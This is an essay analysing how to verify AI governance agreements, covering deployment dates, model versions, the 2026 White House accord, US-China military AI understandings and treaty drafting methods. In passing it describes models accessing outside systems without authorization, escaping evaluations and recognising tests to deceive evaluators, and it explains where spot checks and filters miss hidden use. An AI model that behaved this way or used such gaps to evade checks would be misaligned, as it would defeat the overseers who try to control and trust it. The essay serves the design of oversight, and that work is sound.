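Public availability is the easiest thing to establish. An inspector can open an account, ask the model a question and keep a dated copy of the answer. Access may differ by country and price plan, so several inspectors should try from different places. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and record their hash.

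Inspectors would need access records to date the earlier stages. For each version of the model, they would want every account's owner, terms of access and date of first request. With these they could establish most of the dates in the table before the parties had agreed which one counts as deployment. The records would not reveal a partner's use of the model if an employee ran the partner's requests from a staff account.

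Inspectors must also confirm which model answers a request, because a company can send some of a product's requests to a different model without changing the product's name. They could use proofs of inference or re-run a sample of requests, although the same model can give slightly different results each time, a problem that Baker and colleagues also examine. If 1% of requests went to an unapproved model, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But if the unapproved model served only a single customer, who made one in every 100,000 requests, the chance would be 0.3%. Random checks of ordinary traffic are therefore unlikely to detect secret access for a few partners.

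To check that the company is serving the model that evaluators tested, a verifier can compare hashes of the two sets of weights. Matching weights are necessary but may not be enough, because the surrounding software also determines what a model can do. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex had no network access by default when it ran on OpenAI's servers, but users could turn it on for individual projects. If evaluators had tested the model only without network access, a customer could have used identical weights under conditions the evaluators never tested.

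The last check is for inference that nobody has declared. Lifland considers a rule that delays a model's internal use, and lists what inspectors would have to establish:

- No internal job runs the restricted model.
- Work for customers is really for customers, and doesn't return to the company as AI research.
- The company isn't using another company's released model to do the research instead.
- All of the company's chips are accounted for.

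Small gaps in the accounting matter more for deployment than for training. In the best case that Kimpson and colleagues calculated, a site with 10,000 chips could hide the output of about 590 of them. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so 590 H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed could produce about 29,500 tokens per second from a model with a trillion parameters. That is enough for 590 copies, each writing 50 tokens per second. This many chips would be far too few to train a frontier model in a few months, but they could support a large programming team.

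### Which version did they approve?

Even if everyone agrees on the deployment date, they may disagree about what the company deployed, because developers keep changing their models. Anthropic's staff used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still being trained, according to a company document that Pistillo quotes. In the invented example, the programmers who started in February might have used a model with the same name as the one the public got in April but different parameters.

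A hash of a model's weights is too strict a test of whether an updated model is still the same model, because it changes if a single parameter does, while a name is too loose because the company can keep it through any number of updates. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version, which is a standard somewhere in between. It leaves each developer to describe in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so two companies could make the same change and only one of them would owe a report.

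The amount of computing used for an update doesn't settle the question either. A short round of fine-tuning might teach a model to answer dangerous requests it used to refuse, while a much longer one might only improve its Portuguese. Under EU rules, a company that makes large enough changes to another company's model becomes the provider, but the European Commission requires it to document only those changes and the new training data. That may be fair to the company, but an inspector needs to know how the whole modified model behaves.

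Small updates also add up. Suppose evaluators approved a model that refused 99% of dangerous test requests, and each monthly update lowers that figure by one percentage point. After a year, the model refuses only 87%. A rule that requires new approval after a drop of more than two points would never apply if inspectors compared each version with the one before. If they compared each version with the approved one, the rule would apply at the third update. To do this, they would need to keep the original tests and be able to run them on any later version.

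An overly strict rule could make a model less safe. An approval might cover only one exact set of weights. If the company then learns that users have found a way around the model's refusals, it can either leave the weakness in place while it waits for a new approval or fix the model immediately and serve an unapproved version.

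## Terms of conduct: robust controls, alignment and human involvement

The last term in the specimen clause, "robust controls", is about how well a company does something. Two agreements made in autumn 2026 depend on terms like this. One is an accord between the White House and six AI companies, and the other is an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents about AI in military decisions.

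### The White House accord, clause by clause

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and fits on one page. The term in its title has no settled meaning. Nautilus points out that researchers use "superintelligence" for an AI that exceeds humans in every respect, which most experts think does not exist yet. The White House now uses the term for AI in general. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, an executive order issued the same day directed officials to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

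The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's wording. The accord begins by stating that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have "robust internal processes and controls" so that their technology "behaves as intended". It then lists four layers of controls and audits.

The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment. Alignment means, roughly, that a model pursues the goals its developers want it to. The controls must also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". An inspector can check that monitoring software is running and which models it covers. Checking whether access was unintended is harder, because companies deliberately ask models to break into systems when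 testing their cybersecurity skills. Whether a break-in was intended depends on what the developer had in mind, and the developer can give a different account afterwards. Much of this difficulty would go away if, before each test, the developer sealed a list of the systems the model may access.

It is also unclear whether the companies promised a result or an effort in this layer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* counts four cases in which Anthropic's models got into outside systems without authorization, and adds that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own. If the companies promised that such access would never happen, half of the signatories would have broken the accord had it been in force at the time. They could have complied fully despite these incidents if they promised only to put controls in place against such access.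 The verb "implement" favours this weaker reading.

Under the second layer, each company should "empower" an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Verifiers can use an organisation chart to confirm that the team exists, but they have to judge whether it is empowered. A record of the team stopping a training run over a manager's objection would be good evidence that it is.

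The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator. Anyone who sees the contract can confirm that a company has hired one. But according to National Law Review, the accord does not specify the auditor's qualifications, the standard of independence, the testing methods, or any duty to report or publish the results. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an auditing firm describes an evaluator that helped design the controls it reviews, accepts a narrow scope, and issues a favorable report. Two companies could keep the same promise through audits of very different rigor. Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord's text does leave these standards out.

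Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes the reported problems. Inspectors can check who sits on the committee and read its minutes. National Law Review notes that nothing prescribes what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

The phrase "operating as intended" may matter more than "robust". The internal team and the external auditor both assess whether the controls meet that standard, but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it designs a filter to stop 60% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and the filter stops 60%, the auditor can truthfully say that it is operating as intended. This lends some support to the complaint by Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor quoted in Nautilus, that the accord lets companies define safety on their own terms. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s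 ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, makes a similar point about the scope of the oversight.

### What the December milestones settle

On December 3 the White House announced dates for parts of the accord. CNA quotes most of them. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes more of the statement's wording on technical controls than CNA does.

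| Milestone | Date | What an inspector could settle | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | December 31, 2026 | Whether the team exists | Whether it can overrule anyone |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | Whether there is a contract | Independence, scope and access |
| Announce a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls | December 31, 2026 | Whether the company announced one | When the controls will start, and whether they will work |
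| Have minimum standards for internal controls | January 31, 2027 | Whether the standards exist | How demanding they are |
| Board committee meets to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | Whether it met | What it measured compliance against |

Every milestone requires that something exist or have happened, so a missed date is a clear failure that nobody can explain away as a different reading of "robust". But a company could meet the third milestone with a roadmap that schedules its technical controls for 2029. The last milestone is also weaker than it looks, because the companies say only that they "will aim" to have the committee meet by then.

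The minimum standards are the most promising item because they could supply the definition that the accord lacks. For example, if a standard required a filter to stop 99% of the attacks in a fixed test, two inspectors could agree on whether the filter met it. However, the White House calls them "minimum internal standards", which might mean one minimum for all six companies or a separate one for each. Each company must also hire its auditor a month before the standards are due, so the company and auditor may negotiate the scope of the audit before they know what the auditor will have to test.

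AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post hostile to the accord, claims that every frontier developer already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, some companies could meet most of the milestones by renaming what they already had. That wouldn't be dishonest, but the other signatories would learn very little about whether anyone's models had become safer.

### Why "believe" and "should" are hard to break

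The accord's key sentence says that its signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticizes both verbs as "unfalsifiable". Its author negotiated agreements for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews the national security risks of foreign investments, and argues that any government lawyer would strike such words from a CFIUS agreement.

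The objection is sound for statements about what a company *should* do. A company that hires no auditor has not contradicted the statement that it should hire one, and might even agree with it and regret not hiring one. But the statement "Each company will hire an auditor by December 31" will be either true or false on January 1.

The article adds that "will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This slightly understates the commitment, because the companies also write in the closing sentence, which The Western Journal quotes, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", meaning the controls and audits. Without a date, that promise is difficult to break, since a company that has done nothing can always claim that it is about to start. The December milestones fix this problem where they attach a date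 to an act, but they do not define the accord's adjectives.

By law, a CFIUS agreement must be effective, verifiable, and "monitorable and enforceable". A term in the accord can meet one of the first two tests without meeting the other. The promise to hire an auditor is easy to verify but may have no effect on risk. Robust controls would be effective almost by definition, but nobody can verify them until someone defines "robust". Writing a clause that passes both tests takes much more work than choosing a firmer verb, because the drafter has to find a fact that inspectors can establish and that also makes a dangerous failure less likely.

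Monitoring would require someone to keep receiving evidence after the first audit. The accord sends the reports to the company's own board and doesn't require anyone to publish them. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) finds no stated consequences for a company that ignores the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Supporters, for example in Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026), expect lawsuits, lost customers and worried investors to enforce it instead. That could work after a visible disaster, but it is less likely to work on a weak control that hasn't failed yet, because customers and investors can't see the weakness.

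Federal regulators may provide another check. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But a company deceives people only if it tells them something misleading. It would be fairly simple to show that a company had falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but harder to show that its claim to have robust controls was false, and the company would probably defend that claim as an opinion.

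### The case for starting loose

There is a reasonable case for signing a vague accord. National Law Review suggests that a requirement for effective controls and independent testing may outlast a rule specifying how companies must build their models. AI changes quickly, and a rule requiring a filter on customers' requests would not have stopped the models that broke out of their evaluations in July. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain unanswered.

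On this view, the loose words are placeholders. Companies hire auditors, the auditors try different methods, and the regular meetings let everyone compare results and settle on the methods that work. The accord states that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps" into law, and legislators would then be able to copy practices that had already been tested.

This plan's weakness is that the companies choose the standard. Elon Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework". All six companies want to pass, so they have little reason to agree on a test that one of them would fail. Experience with voluntary pledges is also discouraging. The accord closely resembles one that many of the same firms made with President Biden in 2023, which outside researchers later scored. Ben Buchanan, who helped draft the 2023 accord, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives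 Biden-era model*, that the government had recognised even then that pledges alone would not be enough.

Starting with loose terms seems defensible if the companies keep full records from the first day and someone outside the companies can reject a standard that is too weak. The January deadline is an opportunity to reject one, but the accord gives nobody the authority to do so.

### Checking that a process exists, or that it works

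A process check establishes whether a company has a control and follows its own procedure, while an outcome check measures whether the control prevents what it is supposed to. An auditor could run both checks on the same filter and form opposite impressions of the company.

Suppose a company uses a filter to screen requests for help with cyberattacks. An auditor first confirms that the filter checks every request, that staff review each alert within a day, and that managers sign a monthly report. The company meets all three requirements. The auditor then sends in 1,000 dangerous requests written in disguised language, and the filter misses 80 of them. The first results were accurate, but a customer who read only those would not know that the filter misses 8% of dangerous requests disguised in a fairly simple way.

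Auditors have several reasons to drift towards process checks. These checks are cheaper, they need less access to the model, and two auditors will usually agree on the result. A term such as "managers sign a monthly report" therefore easily passes the two-inspectors test. It is also easier to tell a paying client that a signature is missing than that its main safeguard doesn't work. If the parties ask only for terms that inspectors can apply consistently, they may end up with an agreement that mostly checks paperwork rather than whether the safeguards work.

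Companies have arguably already deployed controls that did not work. Sanger writes that, by the companies' own accounting, the layered warning systems of the past few years "have clearly failed", and that the companies discovered virtually all the recent incidents after the fact. An auditor who checked only whether these systems existed would have approved them.

Process checks are still useful for finding breaches. A company with no controls has breached a requirement for robust ones, however "robust" is defined. If the company does have controls, the check establishes much less, because the parties can still disagree about whether those controls are robust.

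Outcome checks are subject to the same statistical limits as random spot checks. If all 300 of an auditor's test attacks fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. If criminals then made 100,000 attempts, up to about 1,000 might work. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 test attacks, all of which fail. These estimates also assume that real attacks resemble the test attacks.

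Counting real incidents avoids that assumption, but a company finds more incidents if it looks harder. Anthropic's four reported cases could be a sign of poor controls or of unusually thorough searching. An agreement that treated every reported incident as a breach would penalise the company with the best detection and reward one that never checked. Auditors could avoid this problem by staging incidents themselves, so that the result doesn't depend on the company's willingness to report. For example, they could instruct a model to attempt ten escapes without warning the monitoring team, then record how many the team notices and how long it takes.

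Some auditors are beginning to combine the two kinds of check. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' body AICPA and the firm AIUC. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai also points out that people who are good at one kind of check are often not qualified for the other. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers think, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence.

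Even with both kinds of check, the parties must still decide what failure rate they will accept.

### Alignment is harder still

Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist cited by Nautilus, complained that the accord neither defines "alignment" nor proposes a way to measure it. This makes alignment harder to inspect than a filter, whose purpose is at least known. Strictly, the companies committed to monitoring alignment, and no clause sets a level that a model must reach. A company that monitored carefully, found its model badly misaligned and recorded this in a report would have kept that part of its promise. The duties to fix "issues" might then apply if misalignment were judged to be an issue.

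Testing a model's behaviour is the obvious way to check outcomes, but the model may behave well because it recognises the test. If so, even 300,000 clean results might show only that it can recognise tests. This worry now extends beyond American laboratories to China, where a standards committee's safety framework lists models that deceive their evaluators among the risks, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

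Inspectors could compare a model's conduct in announced tests with its conduct in ordinary work, using logs the company sealed beforehand. A large difference would be strong evidence of a problem, but a small one would be weaker evidence of alignment, since the model may have had no opportunity to misbehave. For now, an agreement can sensibly require specific conduct from the model, such as leaving its own monitoring switched on, and provide for recording any violations. Inspectors can't yet determine whether the model is aligned in a deeper sense.

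### Humans "involved" in "major" military actions

The United States and China have put even less in writing about AI. At a September summit they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Prescott (2026) thought in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the summit might be remembered as when both governments and the industry chose ceremony over action.

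Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC what they had agreed about military AI, using the administration's abbreviation "SI". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
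- "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are three different rules. A warship's defences, for example, might shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for anyone's approval. The first version forbids this, unless switching the system on counts as human involvement. The second allows it if shooting down a missile is not a major action. The third doesn't apply, because nobody is launching an operation.

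"Involved" has at least four readings. Suppose an AI system selects 200 targets and the attack takes an hour.

| Reading of "involved" | What the person did | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each strike | Pressed "yes" 200 times | Log of approvals |
| Can stop a strike | Watched a screen and could cancel | Staff rota and a working cancel control |
| Approves the plan | Signed the criteria for choosing targets that morning | Signed order |
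| Activates the system | Switched it on the week before | Activation order |

Even the strictest of these may have little effect. An officer who approves 200 strikes in an hour has an average of 18 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The log would record a human's involvement in every strike, so inspecting it is a process check in the sense above. To learn whether that involvement made any difference, an inspector would want to know how often officers rejected a recommendation and how often they accepted a deliberately planted error.

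"Major" could refer to the number of casualties, the type of weapon, the value of the target or the danger of escalation. An action can be major by one of these criteria but not by another. A single small drone that hits a nuclear command post, for example, kills few people but could start a war. The size of an action may also become clear only afterwards, but an engineer has to decide in advance when the software should wait for a human. It is unclear whether a cyberattack on a power grid would count as a military action at all.

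### What evidence either side could have

Each government can check whether a person makes the firing decisions in its own forces, but it has very little evidence about the other side, because a missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a program decided to fire it. A response within half a second shows that nobody approved it individually, but a response after ten minutes shows almost nothing, because software can be programmed to delay.

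Inspecting the weapons wouldn't help much either, because the requirement for human approval is a software setting that an operator could change after the inspectors left. The two sides also can't rely on civilian oversight for evidence. The Indian Express explains that China's binding rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, and that US regulation doesn't require embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes. Neither the rules nor the evaluators would give a rival state access to military systems.

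The remaining evidence is mostly intelligence and public statements. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Liao describes efforts by China's army to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Both are consistent with a loose reading of human involvement, but a suspicious government could cite either as evidence of bad faith.

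### When there is no text

The understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA. The leaders could have written it down, since Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration at the same gathering that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

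An earlier case shows that even a brief written record helps. In November 2024 the White House reported that the US and Chinese leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Chinese government's summary included the same point, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*. Outsiders could compare the two accounts and see that they matched. The subject was also narrower, and because there are few borderline cases of using a nuclear weapon, the only vague term was "control". Neither side could verify the other's compliance in 2024 any better than it can now, but each knew what the other had claimed.

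The available wording of the 2026 understanding is one official's spoken summary, in English, in three versions. If a dispute arose, there would be no agreed text to consult on the meaning of "major", and no Chinese version to compare with the English. Each government could adopt the reading that suited its existing plans without contradicting anything it had signed. Lower-level officers and engineers would have no instruction to carry out, and a later president could reasonably ask what the country had promised.

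The understanding may still be a useful starting point, because a text is easier to draft once both leaders have accepted the general idea. A useful first version could just list the decisions that always need a named person's approval, beginning with the use of nuclear weapons, and leave the rest for later. Liao thinks both countries still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Working through such scenarios would be one way to identify which decisions belong on the list.

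### The same words in a company's contract

These words also come up when governments buy AI. In 2026, Pentagon contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons were disputed. A supplier has an advantage over a foreign state in verifying compliance, because it may run the model itself.

Suppose a contract forbids "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", and the model runs on the AI company's own servers. The company can log each request, block some kinds, and have its security-cleared staff review samples. It might see a request to sort 10,000 location records by person, but it might not be able to tell whose records they were, whether a court had approved the search, or whether 10,000 counts as "mass". If the model runs on a classified military network instead, the company may see nothing and have to accept the customer's word.

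The parties could avoid those terms by permitting any lawful use. This would be more precise because it would replace two undefined terms with a large body of existing law. But the law may allow uses that the company wanted to rule out, and the customer's own lawyers would usually be the first to interpret it.

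## Turning an undefined term into a test

Replacing "mass surveillance" with "any lawful use" makes a contract easier to apply, but it also changes what the contract forbids. Drafters can make a term testable in other ways that stay closer to its purpose. How much they need these methods depends on how much damage an undefined term does.

### The argument from missing definitions

A pessimist might argue that nobody can verify an agreement with undefined terms at all:

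1. To verify an agreement, someone has to decide whether its terms cover what a party did.
2. If a term has no definition, nobody can decide whether it covers anything.
3. So nobody can verify an agreement with undefined terms.

Inspectors can do a lot before anyone decides what an undefined term covers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research but takes no position on which research the ban should cover. A verifier who used all 28 would still need to know which research was banned before calling anything a breach.

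The second premise is false. The specimen clause doesn't define "large-scale training", but some cases are clear without a definition. On every reasonable reading, a run of several months on 200,000 chips is large-scale and a student's afternoon run on one chip is not.

Without a definition, nobody can settle a *borderline* case from the facts alone. The parties can still verify compliance in clear cases, so the harm from leaving a term undefined depends on how much conduct is borderline.

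Parties can deliberately operate in the range where a term's meaning is disputed. Suppose every reasonable reading of "large-scale" puts the line somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. One party can train at 9 × 10^26 and defend the most permissive reading, while a more scrupulous party stays below 10^25 to be safe. In effect, the more scrupulous party is held to a limit a hundred times lower.

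The term still has some force, because neither party can defend a run of 10^28. Undefined terms could therefore work in an agreement meant to stop only extreme conduct, but probably not in one meant to hold two rivals to the same level.

### Why parties leave terms open

Legal scholars treat this as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and a court gives a standard its content afterwards. Kaplow explains in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) that the law's level of detail is a separate question, since a rule can be crude and a standard can become very detailed after enough rulings. If anyone ever enforces "robust controls", the phrase will get a meaning,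 but perhaps only after the company has acted.

The drafters of a rule pay once, in advance, to work out what it should require, while a standard leaves that work and its cost to everyone who must comply and to whoever judges a dispute. Suppose it would cost $3 million to define "robust" properly, and each dispute over the undefined word would cost $200,000. The definition would pay for itself after 15 disputes, a number that six companies each releasing several models a year could reach quickly. Whether an escaped model counts as "deployed" may come up much less often, so it could be cheaper to leave that question until it arises.

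Legal costs are the smaller part of the problem between rival states, where a dispute over a word is also an accusation of cheating.

Companies sometimes leave contract terms vague on purpose. Takeover agreements commonly let the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change" in the other company, without specifying how large the change must be. The law professors Albert Choi and George Triantis have argued that this vagueness can serve the parties better than a precise figure, partly because the expense of a lawsuit discourages weak claims. Their argument depends on a court that can eventually rule. Two governments without such a court would have no lawsuits to discourage weak claims about a vague term.

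Rivals may also leave a question open because answering it would prevent any agreement. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar arrangement for AI, since Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. This works because inspectors can count fuel rods or chips without settling Taiwan's status. But if two governments leave "large-scale" undefined for the same reason, inspectors will still need a definition to judge compliance.

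### The danger of being precise too soon

Defining a term too early can lock in a poor definition. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start with broad principles for the most advanced AI, closely oversee how developers apply them, and move towards specific rules over time. It warns that specific rules can become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking, although it says some requirements could already be rules.

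Their recommendation rests on seven assumptions, which they list so that readers can dispute them. One is that safety practices are still immature, and another is that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Both seem reasonable for "robust controls".

But Schuett and colleagues write about a regulator with authority over companies. In a treaty between two rivals, nobody has that authority, and each government would judge whether the other's practices were adequate. Their argument therefore supports loose terms in domestic law much better than in a treaty.

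People who propose precise limits often admit that they are measuring a substitute. Scher and Thiergart suggest that ideal coordination might allow dangerous development only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They use a limit on training compute instead because the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough to specify what such an argument must show.

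Drafters can compromise by settling some cases in advance and leaving others open. They can do this in at least six ways, each of which produces errors that favour someone.

### A measurable proxy

Instead of defining a disputed term, an agreement can limit a proxy that can be measured. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They still had to estimate the size of each explosion, but they didn't have to debate what makes a test "large". Scher and colleagues cite this treaty to support their proposed limit on training operations, which they call "an available proxy" for what a model can do.

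The obvious proxy for "large-scale training" is the number of operations used. To test for "robust controls", the parties could require a filter to stop at least 99% of 1,000 test attacks.

Such a proxy can fail a good filter or pass a weak one. A filter that stops exactly 99% of such attacks in the long run would fail the test about 42% of the time by chance, while one that stops only 98.5% would pass about 12% of the time. If the parties allowed five misses instead of ten, fewer weak filters would pass but more good ones would fail, so the pass mark determines whether the company or the public bears most of the errors.

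Parties can also benefit from improving their result on a proxy without improving the thing it stands for. If the 1,000 attacks stay the same, a company can train its filter on them and pass easily while remaining vulnerable to other attacks. The tester can prevent this by writing new attacks each time, although two testers might then write tests of different difficulty. When the proxy is a count of operations, its errors mainly benefit a developer with unusually efficient algorithms, which can build a more dangerous model than its rivals within the same limit.

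### An annex that can change

The parties can put the number in a technical annex that is easier to amend than the agreement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, would let an agency adjust its two compute thresholds. The agency could lift one of them given "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely, so that decision would depend on an undefined phrase.

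A definition in MIRI's own draft soon needed repair. The version on If Anyone Builds It counts only computing power towards its limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters. The November 2025 version from Scher and colleagues also counts memory, to prevent illegal training runs spread over many small sites. Under the earlier version, a party could have stayed below the limit by building clusters with modest computing power and a lot of memory.

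The two versions also differ on who controls such changes. In the earlier one, a majority of a 15-member council can change a technical definition. In the later one, the council starts with only the United States and China, and either can veto a change. A veto protects a party from a definition it never accepted, but it also lets a party keep an outdated number that benefits it. Suppose one state's algorithms improve until it can build a forbidden capability with a tenth of the permitted operations. That state would have a strong reason to block a lower limit, and it could claim to be respecting the agreed text.

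Majority voting can be abused in a different way. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, revising the treaty's purposes requires every party's consent, but revising its definitions doesn't. A majority could try to ban nearly all training by cutting a threshold a thousandfold and calling the change technical. The parties could guard against this by limiting how much a number in an annex can change in one year, perhaps to a factor of ten.

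An annex can also be used to defer unsolved problems. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip and the full list of chip-making equipment to future annexes. That is reasonable in a draft, but if the treaty were signed before those annexes were written, it would still contain undefined terms.

### Readings declared in advance

If the parties can't agree on what a term means, each can file its own definition before the agreement takes effect. One government might declare that it will treat a model as deployed once any outsider has an account, and the other that it will do so only once the model is on general sale. Inspectors could then check each government against its own declaration.

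Declaring definitions in advance exposes a party that later changes them. If the company with six possible deployment dates had declared beforehand that a public preview counts, it couldn't argue afterwards that only paid sales count. OpenAI published its clarification of "in conjunction with" alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, when the safeguards for that release were already settled. A declaration filed six months earlier would have been much more persuasive.

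The party with the loosest reading gains most. If each party is bound only by the reading it declares, the more careful government accepts a stricter limit and gets nothing in return. The parties could agree that each may rely on the other's looser reading, but then both would probably end up with the looser one. They would at least learn this before signing, when they can still refuse.

A party can also exploit the process by submitting a declaration as vague as the original term, such as "we consider a model deployed when it is in general use". The other side should be able to send back any declaration that fails the two-inspectors test.

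Someone has to be available to answer questions that come up later. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets researchers ask a division of the new agency, before they begin, whether the research ban covers their work. The division has an incentive to be cautious, because it would be blamed for approving a dangerous project but would hear little about a harmless one it had stopped. Researchers could respond by describing their projects as blandly as possible, so an approval should cover only the work described.

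### Lists of examples

Drafters can also name cases that a term covers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the ships that its parties had to scrap. Scher and colleagues use the same method for clusters that need monitoring. Their examples include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, a pod of 32 Google TPUv6e chips and "every supercomputer".

A list for "capabilities research" might include generating training data and testing new training methods, and exclude answering customers' requests under a contract that forbids training on those requests. Two inspectors should agree about any activity on the list. They would have to argue about other activities by comparing them with the listed ones, which is still easier than working from the undefined term alone.

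Omissions from a list usually favour the inspected party. If a list names five kinds of research and a company does a sixth, the company can claim that the drafters left it out deliberately. The drafters can weaken that claim by writing that the list is not complete, but then it is again unclear whether the sixth kind is covered. A company can also design its work around the examples. Scher and colleagues expect this problem with the term "AI", because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to find another route to superintelligence. They chose a broad definition instead, but concede that it may be too broad and needs refining to exclude obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers.

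For training runs above 10^22 operations, the draft permits only techniques on an approved list. A new method is forbidden until the agency adds it, so omissions from the list now hurt developers instead of helping them, even when their ideas are harmless. A developer might present a new technique as a minor variant of an approved one. To get a valuable invention approved, a developer would have to show it to an international body, and some would rather not use it at all.

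### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is conduct that counts as compliant whatever the wider term turns out to mean. For example, Scher and colleagues exempt training runs below 10^22 operations. They estimate that a run of that size would take about a week on 16 H100s, so hobbyists wouldn't exceed the limit by accident.

Errors in the safe harbour favour the inspected party, because any dangerous work that falls inside it is protected. The party can also split forbidden work into permitted pieces. Two hundred runs, each just under the line of 10^22 operations and starting from the previous run's saved model, would total about 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the level at which the draft bans a single run. This would take about four years on 16 H100s and about a day and a half on 16,000, but a cluster of 16,000 would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors might notice the series. The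 safe harbour is therefore fairly secure only because a second limit keeps unmonitored clusters small.

For "robust controls", the parties might agree that no one can challenge a company's compliance for 90 days after an independent tester has tried and failed to break its safeguards. This gives the company certainty and a reason to invite testers, but also a reason to choose a lenient tester and to stop improving its safeguards once it has passed. The protection should end early if someone demonstrates a successful attack.

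Scher and colleagues would also let the agency exempt particular fields, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even for very large runs. Exemptions based on purpose bring back the problem of classifying research, since a developer could apply for one for a general model trained partly on medical records.

### Presumptions

A presumption is a rule for what inspectors should conclude when evidence is missing. It usually puts the burden of proof on whoever is better able to provide that evidence. Suppose a company reports that 45% of its compute went to capabilities research, just under the specimen clause's limit of half. Its logs show that another 48% went to other work, leaving 7% unexplained. If unexplained compute is presumed to be capabilities research, the total is 52% and the company is in breach unless it can show what the 7% was used for.

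MIRI's draft goes much further. It defines artificial superintelligence as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, or easily prove that a developer was trying to build it. The draft therefore presumes the aim. If AI development is not explicitly authorised and violates the draft's training limits, the parties must assume that it is meant to create superintelligence. An unanswerable question about intention becomes two questions about records:

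- Did the agency authorise the work?
- Did the work violate the limits?

A run of 5 × 10^22 operations is below the ban but above the level that requires approval. A developer that carried out such a run without telling anyone would break a duty in the article on training, but it is unclear whether that duty is one of the "limits" that trigger the presumption.

In the If Anyone Builds It version, a state with credible evidence of activities "aimed at" superintelligence that violate the treaty may take protective action, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies the state must first try measures such as sanctions. But the presumption means the state doesn't have to prove the aim, which would otherwise be the hardest part of its case.

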